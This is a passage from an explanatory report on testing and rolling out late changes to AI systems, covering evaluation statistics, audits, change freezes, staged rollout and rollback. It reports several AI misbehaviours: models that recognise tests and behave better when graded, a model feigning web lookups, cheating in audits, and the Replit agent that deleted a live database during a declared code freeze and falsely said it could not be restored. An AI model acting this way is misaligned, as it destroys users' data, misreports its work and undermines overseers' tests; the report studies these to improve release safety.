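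Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 tasks, because early changes to a product usually have large effects. With 50 separate tasks per version, however, a team can reliably detect a fall from a 70% pass rate only if it is about 27 points or more, so a suite of that size will catch a broken prompt but can't be relied on to catch a slightly worse one.

A team without thousands of tasks can run each one several times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise that comes from the choice of questions from the noise in a model's answers to the same question. Repetition reduces only the noise in the answers, but that is usually the larger of the two. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Comparing them question by question lowered this threshold to 8 points, and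 averaging repeated answers as well lowered it to between 2 and 4. Repeated runs add no information about situations the test suite doesn't cover.

Kaplan recommends first comparing the unchanged system with itself. If two runs of the old prompt differ by two points, a two-point fall under the new prompt is weak evidence that the new prompt is worse. This check helps because published error margins are often too narrow. Kaplan cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software gives standard errors 40% to 60% too small. With errors of that size, a difference that just reaches the 5% level would arise by chance 24% to 43% of the time.

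### What a clean run leaves possible

When testing for a rare, serious fault, the team hopes to see no failures. If the fault occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n clean trials the team can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when somebody reports an operation with no complications.

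After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be just under 1%. At a million conversations a day, that would be almost 10,000 failures. Lowering that upper limit to 0.01% takes 30,000 trials without a failure.

The rule also holds only if the trials resemble real use, the trials are independent, and the grader detects every failure. If the grader detects only half, the limit after 300 clean trials doubles to about 2%. Running 100 tasks three times each does not give 300 independent trials.

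### Faults nobody thought to test for

A fixed test suite covers only situations that someone has imagined or already seen go wrong. GPT-5.1, for example, developed a habit of using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had looked something up, and OpenAI was not tracking that fault at the time.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method OpenAI developed to find such faults. The method takes recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Other models then search the replies for known and new kinds of misbehaviour. A retrospective test on GPT-5.1 showed that the method would have revealed the calculator habit before release.

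The simulation also got the direction of change right in 12 of the 13 cases where a kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 right. The simulation's estimates of exact rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, it estimated 1.7 cases of the calculator habit per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, its estimates for GPT-5.4 were on average no better than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model.

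The same method would suit a late prompt edit. A team could generate the next reply in each real conversation under both the old and new prompts, then compare the two directly on questions users actually ask. A company without its own conversations could use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, but Williams and colleagues correctly predicted only 64% of the time which of two models would do better when they used it.

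Anthropic uses automated audits to search for unexpected behaviour because models now have more possible behaviours than people can test by hand. In its open-source tool Petri, an auditor model receives a short instruction, invents a scenario and talks to the model under test. Another model then judges the transcript. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. *AuditBench* (2026) ran 106 scenarios three times each, for about 318 transcripts per model.

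An audit of that size can reveal a serious, unexpected problem, but its scenarios are meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the share of bad transcripts does not show how often the model would behave badly in ordinary use. According to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), results can also change with the background material the auditor receives, so a team comparing two prompts should keep that material the same. When an audit produces one alarming transcript, Anthropic suggests asking whether a similar situation could arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way outside a test.

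Models can often distinguish tests from real use, and may behave better in tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, along with 5.4% of real conversations. This matters little for most late prompt edits, because both versions are tested in the same way and a contradiction or broken format will usually appear anyway. It matters more for a changed reward, which could train a model to behave well only when it expects to be graded. Making a test more realistic may not always change the result. In a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code raised a measure of realism from 4.6% to 32.8% but did not significantly change how often the models cheated.

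A late change may be tested at different settings from the product's, which can hide bad behaviour. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. The experiment used deliberately bad data, but a team that cuts a model's thinking time on the last evening to make it faster should repeat its behaviour tests at the new setting.

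### What more computing power can shorten

Computers can run many trials at once. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nubank, a digital bank, can run 100 simulated customer conversations with its support chatbot in under ten minutes on average. The simulation showed that manually revising the chatbot's prompt and rules for using its tools had increased the share of conversations passed to a human unnecessarily from 22.4% to 34%. The team corrected this before any customer saw it.

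The simulated customers were not very realistic. In tests of an earlier Nubank chatbot, only 22.4% of them wrote 50 words or fewer in a whole conversation, compared with 89% of real customers. The simulation also used imitations of most of the bank's systems, so it could not reveal delays, database errors or unwanted changes to an account. Nubank uses live experiments when differences are small or unclear.

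More computing power does little to speed up the work people have to do, such as writing new tasks, agreeing on what counts as a failure and reading transcripts. It also doesn't speed up an A/B test, which needs enough customers to use the system. Anthropic says such a test takes days or weeks to give a significant result.

Some effects only appear after weeks of use, such as when a lonely user comes to depend on a flattering chatbot, or a programmer stops checking its code. Simulated users can imitate such changes only in the ways their designers expect. Williams and colleagues generated only the next reply in each conversation, so their method cannot show how people adapt. The method also usually misses very rare faults. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

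### Two hours before a launch

In an invented example, a shop will launch a customer-service chatbot at 8 PM. At 6 PM, a manager asks for a new line in the system prompt: "Do not speculate about delivery dates." The line could also stop the chatbot from giving dates it knows. The team has four people, a suite of 600 tasks and enough computing power to run everything it needs in about half an hour.

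| Time | Work | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | Save the old prompt; write down the intended effect and the results that would stop the change | Disagreement about what the line is for |
| 6:10 | Check the output format; run 30 tasks, including ten new ones about delivery dates | A broken prompt, or a line the model misreads |
| 6:25 | Run all 600 tasks with the new prompt and twice with the old one; run 300 realistic conversations with the new prompt | A fall of about 5 points, and serious failures that are fairly common |
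| 7:00 | Read the tasks that one prompt passed and the other failed | Whether the failures are real or the grader's mistakes |
| 7:40 | Decide | |

The team should run the quickest checks first, because a failure there makes the rest unnecessary. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends automatic format checks and a few cases that expose the model's characteristic behaviour. Some of the new tasks should contain a confirmed delivery date, to test whether the chatbot gives it. The team should test the exact version that customers will get. After the faults in Claude Code, Anthropic promised to have more of its own staff do this.

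If the prompts disagree on 20% of the tasks, the team will have 120 cases to read, or 30 per person. The team does not ablate the rest of the prompt or test for drops of less than about five points, failures rarer than 1%, or anything that takes weeks to appear.

Suppose the new prompt scores one point lower. With 600 tasks and 20% disagreement, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 4.6 points to a gain of 2.6. The difference is not significant, but the line could still be harmful. If the team decided at 6:00 to accept a fall of at most three points, this result is too weak to justify the change, though it would be just good enough with a limit of five. Setting the limit beforehand matters because at 7:40 everyone will be tempted to choose one that allows the launch.

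When the result is too weak, the shop should normally launch with the old prompt, which has been through the usual checks. But if the new line fixes a serious known fault, such as promises of next-day delivery that the shop cannot keep, the old prompt may do more harm than a possible fall of four or five points. The shop could also postpone the launch.

The team should not rely on averages to judge the risk of severe failures. If the chatbot reveals another customer's address even once in the 300 conversations, the team should stop and find out why, whichever prompt it was using. Even 300 conversations without a leak would not be enough to approve a late edit to the rules for checking a customer's identity, because the chatbot could still leak information in nearly 1% of conversations.

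If the reward changes, the team cannot retrain and retest the model in two hours, so it should launch with the previous model or wait.

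## Change freezes and their exceptions

The shop with the late request about delivery dates could have avoided the problem by announcing, a week earlier, that the system prompt was closed to changes. A change freeze like this has a cut-off date, a list of exceptions and someone who can grant them. No AI laboratory appears to have published such rules for its prompts or rewards, but the makers of Chrome and Firefox publish detailed freeze rules for their browsers.

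### How Chrome and Firefox close a release

Chrome and Firefox developers keep working during a freeze. On a set day, each project copies its code to a separate branch, which becomes the next release. Changes made to the main code after that day go into a later release. Anyone who wants to change the branch has to ask for an exception, which Chrome's developers call a merge and Firefox's call an uplift.

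Chromium is the open-source project behind Chrome. Its *Chrome Release Cycle*, written for an earlier four-week cycle, requires developers to finish new features by branch day or leave them for the next release. Branch day is fixed, but the release date can move if a serious fault turns up late, so the fault need not shorten testing.

Under Chromium's *Merge Request Process*, developers should normally put a fix into Canary, a test version of the browser, and watch it for 24 hours before asking for a merge. A program approves the clearest cases, and release managers decide the rest, usually within two business days. The standard for approval rises at the "stable cut", when the project builds its release candidate.

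Chrome moved from a four-week to a two-week release cycle in September 2026, starting with version 153. The table combines the merge rules with the old and new dates for that version, which come from *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026).

| Period | Old plan | New plan | Main fixes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch to stable cut | 15 days | 8 days | Noticeable new regressions, anything that blocks the release, any security fault |
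| Stable cut to release | 14 days | 14 days | Urgent regressions and release blockers, and security faults of at least medium severity |

The shorter cycle roughly halved the first period but left the stricter one at two weeks. An earlier version of the rules raised the standard in smaller steps. For text that users see, Chromium accepted any correction before beta, only urgent corrections during beta, and only emergency ones after the stable cut. Chromium also once required a post-mortem, a written account of what had gone wrong, for every merge it approved more than two weeks after branch day, which gave developers a reason to avoid unnecessary requests. This requirement does not appear in the current rules.

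Firefox's current two-week schedule, described in Mozilla's *Pocket Guide*, has several cut-offs. The last day for risky changes and new features is six days before the code moves to the beta version. Five days later, developers may no longer change or delete text that users see, because volunteers need time to translate it. The beta period lasts another two weeks, and requests for security fixes close near its end.

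Before requesting an uplift, Mozilla tells developers to ask whether the change can wait for the next release and whether they can switch off the faulty feature instead of repairing it, which is usually safer because it adds no new code. Mozilla's *Patch uplifting rules* also require a short written case covering the harm to users if the request is refused, the tests that cover the change, and the reasons for rating its risk low, medium or high. In the last two weeks before a release, managers should consider only fixes serious enough to justify an extra release.

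### Urgent patches at Mozilla

Castelluccio, An and Khomh (2017), in *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?*, studied how such exceptions turned out between September 2014 and August 2016. During that time, a change normally spent six weeks in each of three test versions (Nightly, Aurora and Beta) before reaching the Release version. An uplift skipped at least one of those six-week periods. The 33,664 issue reports in the study included 7,267 uplift requests, some for the same issue in different versions. About 15% of the issues led to at least one request.

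The most common reason was a feature that did not work properly, followed by crashes. Other reasons included security faults, problems with major websites, and adding or removing features. An (2019) extended the analysis in *Understanding the Impact of Release Processes and Practices on Software Quality*.

| | Aurora | Beta | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 4,368 | 2,614 | 285 |
| Issues uplifted | not given | 2,384 | 231 |
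| Uplifts that introduced a fault | 8.8% | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| Median patch size, faulty uplifts | 155 lines | 141 lines | 108 lines |
| Median patch size, other uplifts | 34 lines | 32 lines | 27 lines |
| Uplifts that needed another attempt | 3.5% | 4.3% | 5.6% |

These counts imply that managers accepted about 91% of requests for Beta and 81% for Release, though the studies do not state an acceptance rate. The lower figure fits the stricter rules for Release. Developers who know the rules may also hold back weak requests.

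About one uplift in 12 introduced a fault. Neither study gives the rate for patches that followed the normal release schedule, so the figures cannot show whether exceptions were riskier than ordinary changes. They are also not comparable with Kononenko and colleagues' figure for Mozilla's approved patches, because the studies counted bugs differently.

Faulty uplifts were typically four to five times as large as the others. Part of this difference comes from SZZ's bias against large patches. Faulty uplifts also tended to come from more experienced developers, with a median of 29 earlier commits in Beta compared with 10 for the rest. This is probably selection bias, because teams give the hardest problems to their best people. "If you call in the big guns, then it's a warning sign," one release manager told the researchers.

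The studies also found no significant difference between faulty and sound uplifts in how close they came to the release date. This is weak evidence that lateness did no harm, because a rising standard for accepting changes may have offset a higher risk. Managers said that after the middle of the Beta period they accepted only fixes for serious problems, such as frequent crashes or severe recent regressions.

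An also found that, in a sample of faulty Beta uplifts, 37.5% caused a more severe kind of problem than the one they were meant to fix. If the sample is representative, about 3% of all Beta uplifts did this. These uplifts tended to come closer to the release and get shorter reviews, though the differences could be due to chance. None of the Release uplifts in the sample did more harm than the original problem, but only 17 of them were faulty.

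An estimates that more testing might have prevented about a quarter of the faults that reached users (20 of 73 from Beta uplifts and 3 of 12 from Release uplifts). Other people could reproduce these faults, which either affected widely used features, websites or settings, or showed up in data that Firefox sends to Mozilla.

Managers typically approved a Release uplift within half an hour of the request, but took about three days to reject one. One manager said they delay rejections in case they change their mind or learn something new. People may have discussed the obvious cases beforehand, but half an hour is too short to learn much about an untested patch.

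### The rush before the cut-off

A freeze also gives developers an earlier deadline. According to *Stabilizing a Release*, from Producing OSS, an online book about running open-source projects, developers rush to finish their current changes when they see a release coming. Rahman and Rigby's *Release Stabilization on Linux and Chrome* (2015) found this rush in both projects before stabilisation, the period set aside for repairs. It happened even though both projects released new versions often, so a change that missed one release did not wait long for the next.

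One response is to add a cut-off before the main one. Chromium used to freeze new features two weeks before branch day and warned developers against big, risky changes close to that day. But developers can also rush to get changes in before the earlier cut-off.

Without a freeze, developers would probably rush before the release itself, when no time is left to find their mistakes. Moving a change from the last week to just before a cut-off may raise the chance of a fault (q), because the author has to hurry. It also leaves more time for testing, which lowers the chance of missing the fault (m). The freeze helps as long as

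(q before the cut-off) × (m after longer testing) < (q in the last week) × (m in the last week)

If m is 0.2 for an ordinary change and 0.6 for a late one, as in the earlier invented example, hurry would have to triple q before the freeze did any harm. That is far more than the 47% rise in defects in the study of projects at several sites. But if the extra testing lowers m only from 0.6 to 0.5, a 20% rise in q would cancel the benefit.

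A freeze helps little if the team only repeats the same tests. Several weeks of internal tests did not reveal the harm done by Claude Code's length limit, and another week of those tests probably would not have either. The team would use the time better by trying the product in new ways or following up on testers' vague complaints.

### Changes that wait

Changes can build up during a full freeze. Suppose a team that usually releases ten changes a day stops releasing for five days but keeps preparing them. On the first day afterwards, 60 changes may arrive instead of ten, which raises the number of pairs that could conflict from 45 to 1,770. The FCA also found that smaller, more frequent releases succeed more often, which is another reason to avoid such a batch.

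Chrome and Firefox partly avoid this problem because developers can keep adding changes to the main code. But until early 2026, Mozilla also had a "soft freeze" on the main code. *Soft code freeze for Firefox 148 starts on January 8* (Meehan, 2026) asked developers to avoid risky changes for four days, so that late changes would not invalidate the testing already done. The next month, *Nightly soft freeze discontinuation and updated Beta schedule starting with Firefox 149* (VanderMeulen, 2026) announced that Mozilla would end these freezes.

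Developers had treated the soft freeze much more strictly than Mozilla intended. They were unsure when it started and ended, so they held back changes late in one cycle and early in the next. Mozilla replaced the freeze with a day's delay before the first beta version, an extra beta version near the end, and a promise to remove changes that caused trouble. The current schedule again has a last day for risky changes, but its date is fixed.

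Waiting also has drawbacks for users. Mozilla's *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* reports that finished fixes were taking weeks to reach users and that unplanned releases had become more common. Mozilla therefore scheduled small weekly releases. Even so, some versions needed several follow-up releases, as many as six for Firefox 152, according to Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026). Firefox moved to a full release every two weeks in September 2026.

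Shorter cycles make it easier to refuse an exception, because the change can go out two weeks later. Chrome's developers add that the cause of a regression is quicker to find in a smaller release (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026, *Fresher features, faster fixes*). But more frequent releases do not necessarily reduce emergencies. Castelluccio and colleagues cite a study of 50 popular computer games in which those with rapid releases had a higher share of urgent patches.

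Holding back a fix can reduce how much testing it gets. In the dispute Levin began over late Linux fixes, Torvalds argued that the main development version gets more real use than the test version where fixes would have to wait. A prompt edit could likewise get less testing if it waits in a folder while staff use the old text.

No published study seems to have compared incident rates with and without a freeze. Counting only the incidents during a freeze would be misleading, since fewer changes cause fewer incidents and postponed changes may fail later. A fair comparison would measure harm per change over the whole cycle, including the days after the freeze.

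Any difference in faults after Mozilla dropped its soft freeze could have come from other changes. The company changed the beta schedule at the same time, added the weekly releases two versions later, and then halved the release cycle.

### What a freeze would cover in an AI release

A freeze on the system prompt alone would leave many other ways to change an AI system's behaviour. Developers could still change the reward, the model's weights, any filters that block certain requests or answers, and any tools, such as web search. Each of these, like the prompt, needs a different kind of freeze.

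| Part | What should stay the same | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The scoring code, any models that act as graders, and the weight of each signal | The cut-off must come before the final round of training |
| Model weights | The exact file, identified by its hash | A repair through further training creates a new model to test |
| System prompt | The complete text the model receives | Software may insert the date or other changing facts |
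| Filters | Each filter's version and the score at which it blocks something | A new kind of attack may need a quick response |
| Tools | Their descriptions, permissions and software versions | Websites and other companies' services can change at any time |

The freeze should also cover settings, such as thinking time, and the code that assembles the prompt. In Grok's case, a change to the code around the prompt reactivated obsolete instructions.

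NVIDIA's *Cherrypick Policy*, for two software packages used to train large AI models, covers anything that lands on the release branch, however it got there. The policy applies to code, but an AI company could use the same approach for a whole release by recording a hash of every part and treating any difference in a hash as a change.

Developers would have to freeze the reward first, then the weights, and finally the prompt. The prompt would be easy to change later, but the final tests depend on its wording, much as Firefox's translations depend on the text that users see. Developers should therefore freeze the prompt before those tests begin.

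Mozilla's two questions also apply to prompts. A joke or a preference about tone can usually wait for the next release. If a new line causes trouble, the team can often remove it and return to tested text instead of adding a sentence to correct it. If a new tool behaves badly, switching it off may be safer than writing instructions about when the model should use it. But a filter that fails to block a dangerous request may need repair at once, and a freeze without an emergency exception would prolong the harm.

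### The Replit database

A freeze can also fail because nothing enforces it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. According to his posts on X, the agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

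The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The agent still had permission to run commands on the live database, so following the instruction was the only thing that could have prevented the deletion. The agent also wrote that the data could not be restored, but the rollback worked when Lemkin tried it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and started work on a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing the code. Both measures limit what the agent can do, so they do not depend on how it interprets an instruction.

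This was one customer's project, not the launch of an AI model, but a laboratory that lets agents edit its prompts or training code has the same weakness. At the cut-off, it should remove write access from both people and agents and make the software reject any change without a recorded approval. In an emergency, someone other than the author of the change should be able to restore access quickly, and that access should expire once the repair is in place.

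## Staged rollout and rollback

Some faults will get past review, testing and a freeze. Staged rollout and rollback can limit the harm they do (L), but only if the team notices the faults while few people have the new version.

### From the first users to everyone

Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Velocity*, describe how Microsoft releases changes to successively larger groups, which it calls rings.

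| Ring | Users | Usual time | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff volunteers | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to a week | The feature works, and crashes and similar problems rise by no more than about 10% |
| Employees | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | As above, and people use the product no less |
| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | The feature has its intended effect and does no measurable harm |
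| General public | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | The benefits outweigh any losses |

The whole sequence can take ten weeks. A team changing one line of a prompt would use shorter stages but would face the same choices, starting with who gets the change first. Employees and volunteers tolerate faults and describe them in detail, but they don't represent the public well. Microsoft's employees do similar work and use the product in similar ways, and a chatbot's developers probably seldom ask it about a divorce, so at some point the team needs to test the change on a random sample of ordinary users.

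A staged rollout also needs a comparison group. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, a team should run the old and new versions side by side over the same hours. If it replaces the old version and compares Monday with Sunday, it may mistake people's weekend habits for an effect of the change. At Microsoft, before-and-after comparisons reliably detected only changes of about 10% or more, while side-by-side comparisons often detected changes of less than 1%. A chatbot's developer should assign each user, rather than each message, to a version. Otherwise the old version may have to continue a conversation that the new one has already influenced.

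Google strongly advises trying only one change at a time in this way. The three faulty changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026 affected different groups of users on different dates, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic could not at first tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

Google suggests tracking a few measures, perhaps no more than a dozen, that reflect problems users would notice. For a chatbot, these might include failed answers, refusals, thumbs-down clicks and the share of sampled answers that a grader marks as flattering. The team should calculate each measure separately for the two versions. If 5% of requests go to a version that fails one time in five, those failures add only one percentage point to the overall failure rate, which is easy to miss.

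The small groups used early in a rollout let the team detect only large effects, as with small sets of test tasks. Suppose 2% of users click thumbs-down during the trial. By a rule of thumb from Xia and colleagues, detecting a rise to 2.2% takes about 78,000 users in each group, and detecting a rise to 2.02% takes about 7.8 million.

The team should decide before the release which results would stop it. Microsoft's software alerts staff when a measure crosses a set limit, and teams can set it to shut down a rollout automatically if the harm is extreme. Limits that are too sensitive will stop good releases. With a dozen independent measures and the usual 5% significance level, 46% of harmless releases would trigger at least one alert. At the 1% level, which Xia and colleagues used to evaluate Microsoft's rollouts, 11% would.

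People can also override the rule. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes software that monitors releases on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and can block them. The software once blocked an update in an early group of regions because another component had begun to fail. The update's developers said the failures were unrelated to it, and the release manager let it continue. The software blocked the update again at the next stage, and the developers then found that it was the cause. People are presumably more tempted to override a block just before a launch, so someone who is not responsible for the launch date should make the decision.

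A soak period must last long enough for the conditions that trigger faults to occur. Most catastrophic failures on Azure come within an hour of an update, but one update to networking software caused crashes 24 to 72 hours later. Claude Code's caching bug appeared only after an hour of inactivity, so a 30-minute trial could not have revealed it.

Xia and colleagues recommend seven days for the first two rollout rings of Office. A second week would add only about 20% more users, and they estimate that 3% of rollouts would show a significant problem in the second week but not the first. That estimate assumes that an effect stays the same size over time, so it does not cover harms that grow with use.

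Each expansion needs a fresh comparison, because a larger group can reveal smaller effects. Facebook's *Rapid release at massive scale* describes releasing changes first to employees, then to 2% of production, and then to all of it. The last step exposes 50 times as many users, so a fault that was too rare to see at 2% can then affect many people. Staging is hard to combine with a launch that gives everyone the new system at once. A team can keep the launch date by launching with the tested prompt and giving the late edit to 1% of users the next day.

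### A fault in one conversation in 10,000

Suppose a new prompt causes a serious fault in one conversation in 10,000. The service handles 10 million conversations a day, and 1% of them, or 100,000, get the new prompt, so about ten faults occur each day. If 1% of affected users report the fault, the team can expect 0.1 reports a day, and the chance of any report on the first day is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. A team that plans to expand the rollout after one day without reports will therefore probably release the fault to everyone, causing about 1,000 faults a day.

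| Rollout | Expected detections per day | Chance of any on the first day | Time until the chance is 95% | Faults by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of conversations, 1% of affected users report | 0.1 | 10% | 30 days | 300 |
| 10% of conversations, 1% report | 1 | 63% | 3 days | 300 |
| 1% of conversations, 10% report | 1 | 63% | 3 days | 30 |
| 1% of conversations, software detects half the faults | 5 | 99% | 14 hours | 6 |

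Waiting longer or enlarging the group makes a report more likely, but it does not reduce how many conversations go wrong before the first report. That number averages 100 if one affected user in 100 reports the problem, and better detection reduces it. A small group does limit the damage after the first report. If the team needs a day to confirm the fault and reverse the change, about ten more conversations go wrong at 1% of traffic, compared with 1,000 at full release.

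Detection software also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000 sound conversations, the team will get about 100 false alarms a day along with the five real faults. At two minutes each, one person could read all 105 conversations in three and a half hours, if the company's privacy rules allow it. This daily review is a far smaller burden than a month's delay.

A team can also send copies of real requests to the new version and discard its answers, a method Google calls teeing. This keeps faults from reaching users, but it tests only the next reply, as do OpenAI's simulations with past conversations.

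### What large operators have caught

Over eight months in 2018, the Azure software caught 155 critical failures early in the release of updates to the systems that run customers' virtual machines. It blocked 99.2% of the releases it judged suspicious before they reached production, and the rest soon afterwards. About one alarm in 13 was false. Li and colleagues report that no bad release of this kind caused a high-impact outage during the period. Most of them worked for Microsoft and were assessing their own system. They also had no comparison group of releases without the software, so it is unknown how many of the 155 failures would have spread without it.

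At Office, 35% of rollouts in the first two rings produced a significant change in a measure such as crashes, and in 79% of those cases the change appeared within three days. About 30% of rollouts in the two later rings also produced such a change. These changes were usually smaller than 10%, which would have been hard to detect in the smaller early rings.

The navigation app company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley in *Canary analysis*. They do not explain how Waze made the estimate, and Chamley worked for Google Cloud, which sells services for such releases.

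These figures mostly concern crashes, failed requests and other faults that software can count. No AI company appears to have published how many behavioural faults its early rollout stages catch.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update that the security company sent to its customers' computers. The company released new versions of its program to employees, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent small settings files that specified which suspicious behaviour the program should look for, and it released these without stages.

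At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty settings file, and Windows computers that received it crashed. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a definition file listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. The test files and four earlier releases had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program had never tried to read it. The new file required a particular value, and the program crashed when it tried to read the missing input. An automatic checker had passed the file because the checker was also written for 21 inputs.

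Releasing the file to a few computers first would probably have exposed the fault quickly, because the crash came at the next relevant signal from Windows. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. The number of Windows computers connected to CrowdStrike did not return to about 99% of its earlier level until 29 July, ten days later.

CrowdStrike described the release as part of regular operations, so it was not a late change. But the company treated the file as data, not code, so it did not release it in stages as it did code. A developer that releases models in stages but sends prompt edits to everyone at once has the same gap. CrowdStrike has since added stages for files of this type, with time for measurement between them, and given customers more control over when they receive updates.

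### What early stages miss

Users may like a harmful change, as they did in GPT-4o's A/B test. Their comments can also mislead. When Microsoft tried a new default view in Word for Android, most of the volunteers who commented liked it. But measured engagement rose only among the roughly 30% of users who edited documents, and fell among those who just read them. Quick switches to the other view also rose by 13%. Microsoft redesigned the feature.

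Tracking user behavior worked for Word because readers who disliked the view switched away from it. But people may keep using a chatbot that flatters them, so its developer also needs graders outside the conversation to compare sample answers from both versions.

To detect harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, a company can release the change but keep a small random group of users on the old version, then compare the groups after three months. However, most users will have had the new version for those three months, and the company must keep the old one running.

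A staged rollout can also miss harms because they are rare. Suppose the new prompt is used in 100,000 conversations a day for two weeks, and the team sees no case of a particular severe harm. By the 3/n rule, even if the team would have noticed every case, the harm could still occur as often as once in about 470,000 conversations, or up to 21 times a day after full release. If a single case would be unacceptable, the developer has to rely on earlier tests and filters instead of letting users discover the harm.

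A measure can also track the wrong thing. Google describes a team that judges a 30-minute trial by the number of errors in the past hour, which includes errors from before the trial began. With a chatbot, messages per user may rise because people enjoy the answers or because they have to ask again. Google also recommends absolute limits, since a fault in a shared part of the system can make both versions worse without creating a difference between them.

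### How quickly a change can be withdrawn

How long a fault lasts depends on how quickly people notice it, find the cause and reverse the change. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for other companies' websites, published a timeline of its 25-minute outage on 5 December 2025 that separates these steps (Cloudflare, 2025). A faulty setting began to spread at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network within a minute. Automatic alerts led the company to declare an incident about three minutes after the spread began, at 08:50. Engineers took another 21 minutes to find the cause and decide what to do. They reversed the setting at 09:11, and the reversal was complete a minute later.

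A developer could replace a system prompt on its own servers about as fast. Claude Code's prompt takes longer to replace because it comes with a program that users install. Anthropic removed the length limit in a new version of the program, so people who had not updated presumably kept the faulty prompt.

A model version is slower to withdraw. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt as a stopgap, then began restoring the earlier version the next day, which took about 24 hours. A company can switch faster if it keeps both versions running and only has to redirect users. Google calls this a blue/green deployment and notes that it takes twice the resources, which would be expensive for a large model. An update on customers' own computers may be the slowest to reverse if its damage remains after the update is withdrawn, as happened with CrowdStrike's.

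Deciding to roll back a change can take far longer than the rollback itself. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default thinking effort on 4 March 2026 to make it respond faster, and users soon complained that it seemed less intelligent. The company added notices and a clearer menu to help users choose a higher setting, but most kept the default. It restored the old default on 7 April, 34 days after the change.

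Restoring one part of a system may also leave that part mismatched with the rest. Anthropic wrote the length limit for Opus 4.7, but it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The company has since added guidance to keep changes meant for one model from affecting others. A team that returns to an older model should also restore the prompt and filters that ran with it.

### Emergency fixes

An emergency fix is itself a late change. Its author has little time, may have just been woken up, and can easily justify skipping the usual checks. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues studied fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes they sampled were wrong and affected users. In 27% of the wrong fixes, the developer had never worked on the files involved. Not all of these were emergency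 repairs, and the figures do not show whether haste made the fixes worse. The FCA's much lower figure for emergency changes counts only those that caused an incident.

Cloudflare's December outage began with a change meant to protect customers against a newly disclosed weakness in React, a widely used web technology. Engineers increased how much of each request the company's firewall could inspect, and released this change gradually. They then noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, and switched the tool off through a separate system that sends settings to every server within seconds.

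The engineers followed the standard procedure for switching off a rule, but nobody had used it on a rule of that type before. Using it this time triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served. The engineers had made this small change to help the main repair, but released it without the staged rollout they used for that repair.

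A similar outage had occurred on 18 November, and Cloudflare had not finished the safeguards it promised afterwards. By May 2026, it was releasing most settings gradually, with automatic rollback. If the network receives a file it cannot read, it now keeps using the last working version where possible. More than 200 staff had also practised using emergency access. One of Cloudflare's systems now updates free customers first, which protects paying customers but exposes free customers to any faults first. On an AI service, free users might also ask different questions from businesses, so a first stage without problems would be weaker evidence of how the change would affect businesses.

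Developers can often test even an urgent fix on a small share of traffic for a few minutes before releasing it fully. A delay of s hours allows about s × H of additional harm, where H is the harm the original fault does per hour. If the trial would reveal a bad fix, the delay prevents about q × W × T of harm on average, where q is the chance that the fix is wrong, W is the harm a wrong fix would do per hour, and T is how many hours it would take to notice and reverse it after a full release.

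With q = 0.2 (within Yin and colleagues' range), T = 1 and W = H, it is worth waiting up to 12 minutes. If a wrong fix could do ten times as much harm as the original fault, the limit rises to two hours. Rolling back to a version that has already served all users needs a shorter wait if nothing around that version has changed, because q is then much lower.

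## Releases that cannot be taken back

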